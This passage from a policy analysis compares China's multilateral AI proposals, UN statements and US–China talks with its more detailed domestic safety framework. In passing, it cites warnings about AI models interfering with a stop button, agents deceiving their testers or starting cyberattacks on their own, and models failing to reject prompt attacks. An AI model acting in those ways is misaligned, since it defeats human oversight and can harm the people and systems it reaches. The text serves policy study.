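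The agreement contains nothing on **incidents** as concrete as the "mechanisms for sharing threat information" in the Chinese text of the 2025 Action Plan. Some Chinese commentators expect more. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis in which the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute credits WAICO with coordinating risk levels for large models and responding to AI attacks across borders. Neither task is among the functions Magliveras lists. The institute may be describing what it hopes WAICO will do rather than summarising the treaty.

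SESEC lists three first priorities for WAICO, none of them specifically about safety: training and access to technology, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Graylin and colleagues likewise describe WAICO as an initiative on infrastructure and capacity for poorer countries. They were waiting for its first substantial programme of work to show whether members intended to do anything about safety.

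### China's statements at the UN in 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. In this account, neither country said much about severe risks.

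On 31 July Fu Cong briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations in New York. China Daily reports that Fu described WAICO as complementing the UN's work through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications. That list did not include testing or incident response either. In Fu's summary, Xi's second observation was that AI should remain secure and under human control.

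Asked about regulation, Fu said, "If you have too much regulation, then you stifle innovation," which is fairly close to the American position. Fu added that giving companies free rein could expose societies to the dangers inherent in AI, but the report includes no example of such a danger. The other speakers had more immediate needs. Moses Jeres, a Zambian diplomat, said computing power was still the main constraint for most African countries and welcomed China's promises on it.

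China used more vivid language at the UN in July 2023. MIRI's memo quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, telling the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". Zhang asked for warning and response mechanisms, testing throughout an AI system's life, and a way for people to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2026, Xi also compared AI to a horse, but described it as a "fine steed" that should run both fast and steadily.

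The stop button is the more important detail. Zhang mentioned it more than two years before version 2.0 of the framework recommended one-click controls for extreme situations, so the measure appeared in China's diplomacy first. Zhang did not warn that a model might interfere with the button, which is the newer danger in version 3.0. Still, it is easier to check whether a system has a working off switch than whether it is under human control, and neither Xi's speech nor the reports of Fu's 2026 statements include a demand for an off switch.

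### Talks with Washington

China and the United States had already made one specific commitment on AI in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The commitment covers military use of AI, not AI helping someone build a weapon, but it is clear enough for an official to tell what it rules out.

The talks under President Donald Trump began later than the headlines suggest. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that the two countries had launched a dialogue on AI. In July, TNW wrote that they were still preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump, and Lu described the dialogue as "still taking shape". After Xi and Trump met in late September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The dialogue may well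 be the one reported in May, and the channel was a more concrete addition.

Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

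| What the two sides discussed | Whose account | How specific |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI, September | US announcement | Names a forum, not its subjects |
| A channel for AI incidents, September | US announcement | Names a mechanism |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Trump | General |
| AI "always under human control", November | China's account | General, repeats the 2023 Initiative |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November | Bessent, absent from written statements | Names a use of AI |

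China's phrase repeats the one Xi used in Shanghai, so the written Chinese record of the November meeting adds little to the multilateral texts. The phrase could refer to a commander approving a strike, which would fit Bessent's account, or to a model that evades its developers. If Bessent is right, the two leaders agreed on something more precise than China was prepared to publish. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a firmer commitment. An outsider cannot tell which, and neither government could easily hold the other to an agreement that neither had written down.

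On the evidence so far, the talks with Washington address incidents and military decisions more specifically than the multilateral texts do, but they are no more specific about the dangers themselves. None of these accounts mentions AI helping people make biological weapons, models that deceive their testers or the misuse of open models. Officials may have discussed all three in private. The Zhongjiao institute lists models that could help make biological weapons among the subjects on which China and the US could still cooperate.

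If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government, even though nobody had ordered an attack. A working incident channel could let Washington quickly explain what had happened and help stop the agent, which WAICO is not set up to do.

For the channel to work, officials have to know which incidents to report, how serious they must be and what information to share. Graylin heard a proposal along these lines in Shanghai in July, at a session on cooperation over advanced AI. Its precedent was the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which Washington and Moscow made while they were adversaries. Under the proposal, China and the United States would keep their own laws but share a list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding what is urgent. Several people whom Graylin met also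 supported international standards for safety tests, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubted that the United States would keep to an agreement.

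## Why are China's multilateral texts less specific than its domestic ones?

The two best-supported explanations are that China aims much of its AI diplomacy at developing countries, which mostly ask for access and training, and that its leaders put development ahead of catastrophic risk. International declarations also tend to leave out technical detail, but that doesn't explain why the 2025 Action Plan kept TC260's safety measures and left out the dangers. A division of labour between regulators and diplomats is a weaker explanation than it seems. The idea that China wants to shield its developers from foreign scrutiny is conjecture.

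None of the Chinese officials quoted so far has explained the difference, so the evidence is indirect.

| Explanation | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Genre: texts for many states are always vaguer | Other governments' declarations lose the same things | A declaration that names the dangers |
| Audience: developing countries want other things | China is more specific with other audiences | China uses the same general words in Washington |
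| Division of labour: diplomats write one set of texts, regulators the other | Regulators are specific when they address foreigners | Regulators are general too |
| Caution: detail would invite scrutiny | China hides weaknesses in its models | State bodies publish them |
| Priority: development comes first | Catastrophic risk ranks low at home as well | Leaders accept real costs to reduce it |

### What Europe and Britain signed

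When many governments have to agree on a text, they usually drop whatever any one of them dislikes. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, describes existing international AI documents as mainly non-binding principles.

By comparison, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four kinds of catastrophic risk, which Zhang and colleagues list as loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It also gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

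The EU, Britain, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Parts of it are as general as anything in China's proposals. One passage, quoted by MIRI, calls for AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The declaration has no reporting deadlines or risk tiers, but it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and warns of unintended problems of control and possible catastrophic harm.

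| Text | Gravest dangers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Four named categories | Tests, risk tiers and reporting deadlines |
| Bletchley Declaration | Named briefly | General cooperation |
| TC260's framework | Described in detail | Many measures, but no capability thresholds |
| 2025 Action Plan | Not named | Testing, tiered management and emergency response |

China's Action Plan describes measures more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration but dangers less specifically, even though China had signed the declaration less than two years earlier. Genre can explain why a declaration has no deadlines, but not why a plan that calls for testing doesn't specify what to test for. China also wrote the plan as its own proposal, so it didn't need other governments to agree on each sentence.

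The comparison isn't perfect. The Bletchley summit was about the safety of advanced AI, whereas the Action Plan also covers energy, data and public services. The EU finished its code after signing the summit's declaration, so the declaration couldn't have been a shortened version of the code.

Diplomatic texts are not always vaguer than domestic ones. Britain, for example, signed international warnings about AI well before it had domestic rules to match them. Three years after the Bletchley summit, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in how the country deals with AI. Britain still lacked, among other things, legal powers to examine models, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous systems, and stronger safeguards for releases that developers cannot reverse.

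### What developing countries ask for

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks that Beijing is openly recruiting friends outside the West and that policymakers in Washington "are not the target audience". In its action plan on AI cooperation, published around the time of the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, China's planning agency promises scientific public goods for the Global South.

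There is some evidence of what this audience wants. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 submissions that month. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that governments put capacity building first, while most non-government groups put safety first (Graylin and colleagues). He doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones. But Kazakhstan's president made a similar request at WAIC, proposing a network of AI schools and research centres under WAICO, according to Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026).

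Chinese state media describe the diplomacy in the same way. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) traces WAICO back to the 2023 Initiative, to a UN resolution on building AI capacity and to a Chinese action plan on the same subject. It does not include TC260's framework in that history.

China's choice of what to promote at the UN in September 2025 is stronger evidence. Its diplomats had a detailed safety document available, version 2.0 of the framework, which had come out the week before. Sheehan and Singer point out that China instead used the UN meetings to promote development, launching an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that they call a "relatively vague" invitation to copy China's way of spreading AI through the economy.

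A general proposal is also easier to support. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but won few supporters. The article warns that China's AI proposals, which it considers largely self-serving, could stall too. Chinese diplomats may have drawn a different lesson from the treaty, that offers of training attract more signatures than detailed obligations do.

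But China also uses general language with countries that don't need its training courses. When Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, he again called for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Concordia AI found in 2025 that discussions at APEC, whose members include the United States and Japan, centred more on developing AI than on safety. Officials may be more specific in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

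China has been more specific with specialised audiences. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, it warned that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were "increasingly prominent", and mentioned a workshop it had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The paper's nuclear, biological and cyber sections contained no similar warning about AI, and AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have wanted to draw attention to the workshop. Even so, the central government was willing to name an AI weapons danger to foreigners when it had a forum for discussing it.

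The intended audience explains why China's proposals give so much space to training and access, but it is a less convincing explanation for why they don't mention the dangers at all. A country with few hospitals has good reason to worry about an AI-designed pathogen, and mentioning that risk would not have made the offer of training less attractive.

### Regulators and diplomats

Geopolitechs expected the CAC to handle only domestic rules while WAICO represented China abroad. An article in China Daily describes a similar "two-level architecture", in which the 2023 Initiative and the Action Plan address an international audience while other policies guide the use of AI at home. This division would explain why the multilateral texts are less specific if diplomats knew little about frontier risk or didn't consider it their job.

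There are signs of such a split. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led China's delegation to AI talks with the United States in Geneva in 2024. Chinese scientists have also been blunter than diplomats in the same forums. MIRI records that Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction.

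The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, followed the same pattern in 2025. Its experts proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment. But according to AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not cover AI safety.

However, the CAC also writes general texts when it addresses foreigners. At WAIC in July 2026 it joined other organisations in proposing an initiative to help AI agents from different countries work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) lists common standards, shared infrastructure, cybersecurity measures, ethical requirements and data protection. The summary includes no warning about agents that deceive their testers or start cyberattacks on their own. Two months later, TC260 warned about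 both in version 3.0 of the framework, which it wrote under the CAC's guidance.

In this case the same regulator was addressing different audiences. The CAC may have learned more about agents between July and September, but some of the incidents behind the warnings had already happened by then. Costigan also found a section in the initiative on "respecting diverse governance models", and it is hard to tell other countries exactly how to control an agent while promising to respect whatever they choose.

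The Action Plan's English translators also seem to have consulted TC260's text, so technical knowledge was reaching the people who prepared diplomatic documents. Division of labour explains who presents the texts, but not who removed the mentions of specific dangers or why. An early draft of the Action Plan could settle this. If it showed that diplomats had cut a passage on biological weapons that regulators had included, the case for division of labour would be much stronger.

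### Would more detail invite inspection?

If China had proposed that every country test open-weight models for their ability to help make biological weapons, foreign governments could have cited that proposal when asking DeepSeek for its results. DeepSeek might not have welcomed the request, since it has reportedly not published the risk tests it has already run.

None of the analysts cited here makes this argument outright. The emphasis on sovereignty in China's proposals could be a sign of caution about foreign inspectors, but it also supports other countries' right to regulate Chinese companies. The 2023 Initiative, as quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, calls for respecting other countries' laws and "accepting their legal jurisdiction". A Chinese company that followed this in Kenya would have to accept Kenyan rules, including any on testing.

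Chinese institutions also publish unflattering results, which counts against the idea that Beijing wants to hide every weakness. AI Safety in China reports that when CAICT, a state think tank, tested Chinese coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40 percent of advanced prompt attacks. But publishing a study is less risky than letting a foreign government choose the tests, so caution could still help explain why the multilateral texts are less specific.

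TC260 publishes its warnings in English, so foreign governments can already quote them, and leaving them out of the Action Plan gives Chinese developers little protection. Better evidence that China is being cautious would be a negotiation in which it accepted a general promise on safety and then opposed a particular test.

### Development first

Sheehan and Singer found that China puts development ahead of risk. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an article on the website of CISS, a Tsinghua University research centre, presents this as an advantage, on the grounds that China does not treat governance "solely as a matter of risk control".

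An official could take loss of control over AI seriously and still leave it out of a short document that only has room for higher priorities. CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety, for example, ranks risks by how severe they are, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries because they are likely, though not very severe. Loss of control over human-level AI gets medium-to-low priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

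Ignorance of the risks is a less likely reason. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at WAIC that July that self-improving AI could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The Action Plan came out at the same conference. It isn't known whether Zheng had given the Politburo the same warning.

There is also evidence that Beijing doesn't always put development first. Schaefer thinks Beijing is willing to slow model releases, and connects this to a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries will use. On this account, a delay of a few months could be worthwhile if it made Chinese models more trusted abroad.

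Xiaomeng Lu, who linked the progress of Chinese models to Xi's greater attention to safety, makes a similar point in DigiChina. A country that wants to lead has to respond to shared concerns, including those of the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who called for international "red lines" for AI. If Lu is right, China's proposals should become more specific as its models improve. Xi's July 2026 clause on loss of control was a small step in that direction.

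Priorities alone cannot explain the difference, because the regulators and the diplomats answer to the same leaders. If those leaders considered catastrophic risk secondary, TC260 would also have had little reason to write about it at length. Priorities explain more when combined with the difference in audience. TC260 can cover every risk in a long technical document, while diplomats choose a few subjects that serve development and appeal to the countries they want to win over.

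### Was there much to lose?

Critics could reply that China's diplomats had little of substance to leave out. The framework doesn't require developers to test for the most serious dangers, and China's strongest testing institutions may lack the power to make them do so. Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to companies' unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. CAICT itself observed that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

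Testing has since started to change. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 CAICT added a frontier safety category, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, to its main benchmark. Triolo also saw a major change in Chinese thinking between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, and reported that laboratories, universities and standards bodies now divide the work of evaluation among themselves.

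Foreign governments missed out on information, though the critics are right that they missed out on few real obligations. An official in Lesotho would have a much better idea of what to ask a company selling a chatbot after reading that AI could help an amateur make a nerve agent than after reading about "misuse and abuse."

### Can general wording lead to commitments?

The best argument for repeating general phrases is the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which turned "human control" into a rule about nuclear weapons. It came six months after the two countries' first official AI talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with producing the agreement and expresses hope that the new dialogue will lead to more.

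The ChinaFile contributor who described the Geneva delegation judged the talks a failure, but also cited the nuclear agreement as a sign that progress was possible. The agreement followed the talks, but that doesn't prove the talks caused it, since both governments may have wanted it anyway.

A leader's general words can make it safer for officials to add something more precise. Version 3.0 of the framework is a weaker example of this from inside China. In it, TC260 attached its warning about runaway agents to wording close to Xi's Shanghai speech. But the principle was already in version 2.0, so Xi may have supplied only the phrasing.

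Sceptics expect much less. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by pressure through export controls. Critics described in ChinaFile think China will use talks as a "performative cover" for complaining about those controls. The record partly supports them. China has called for human control since 2023, and Xi was still calling for cooperation on safety in November 2026 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In those three years, China's calls for human control led to one specific public commitment, with one country. China has also dropped its 2023 request for a stop button from its main proposals, so wording can become less specific over time.

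Graylin agrees with the sceptics about Beijing's motives, but he thinks an arrangement can be useful even if China joins it for appearances. If both countries used the same definitions for AI incidents, for example, each could check the other's reports more easily. This is a good argument for detailed arrangements, but it doesn't apply to a phrase that each government can interpret as it likes.

The same ChinaFile contributor suggests that Washington and Beijing could agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers check whether a customer is trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. Both governments already say they want to keep AI from people who would misuse it. Agreeing on screening would be a practical test of whether they can turn that aim into specific steps for companies.
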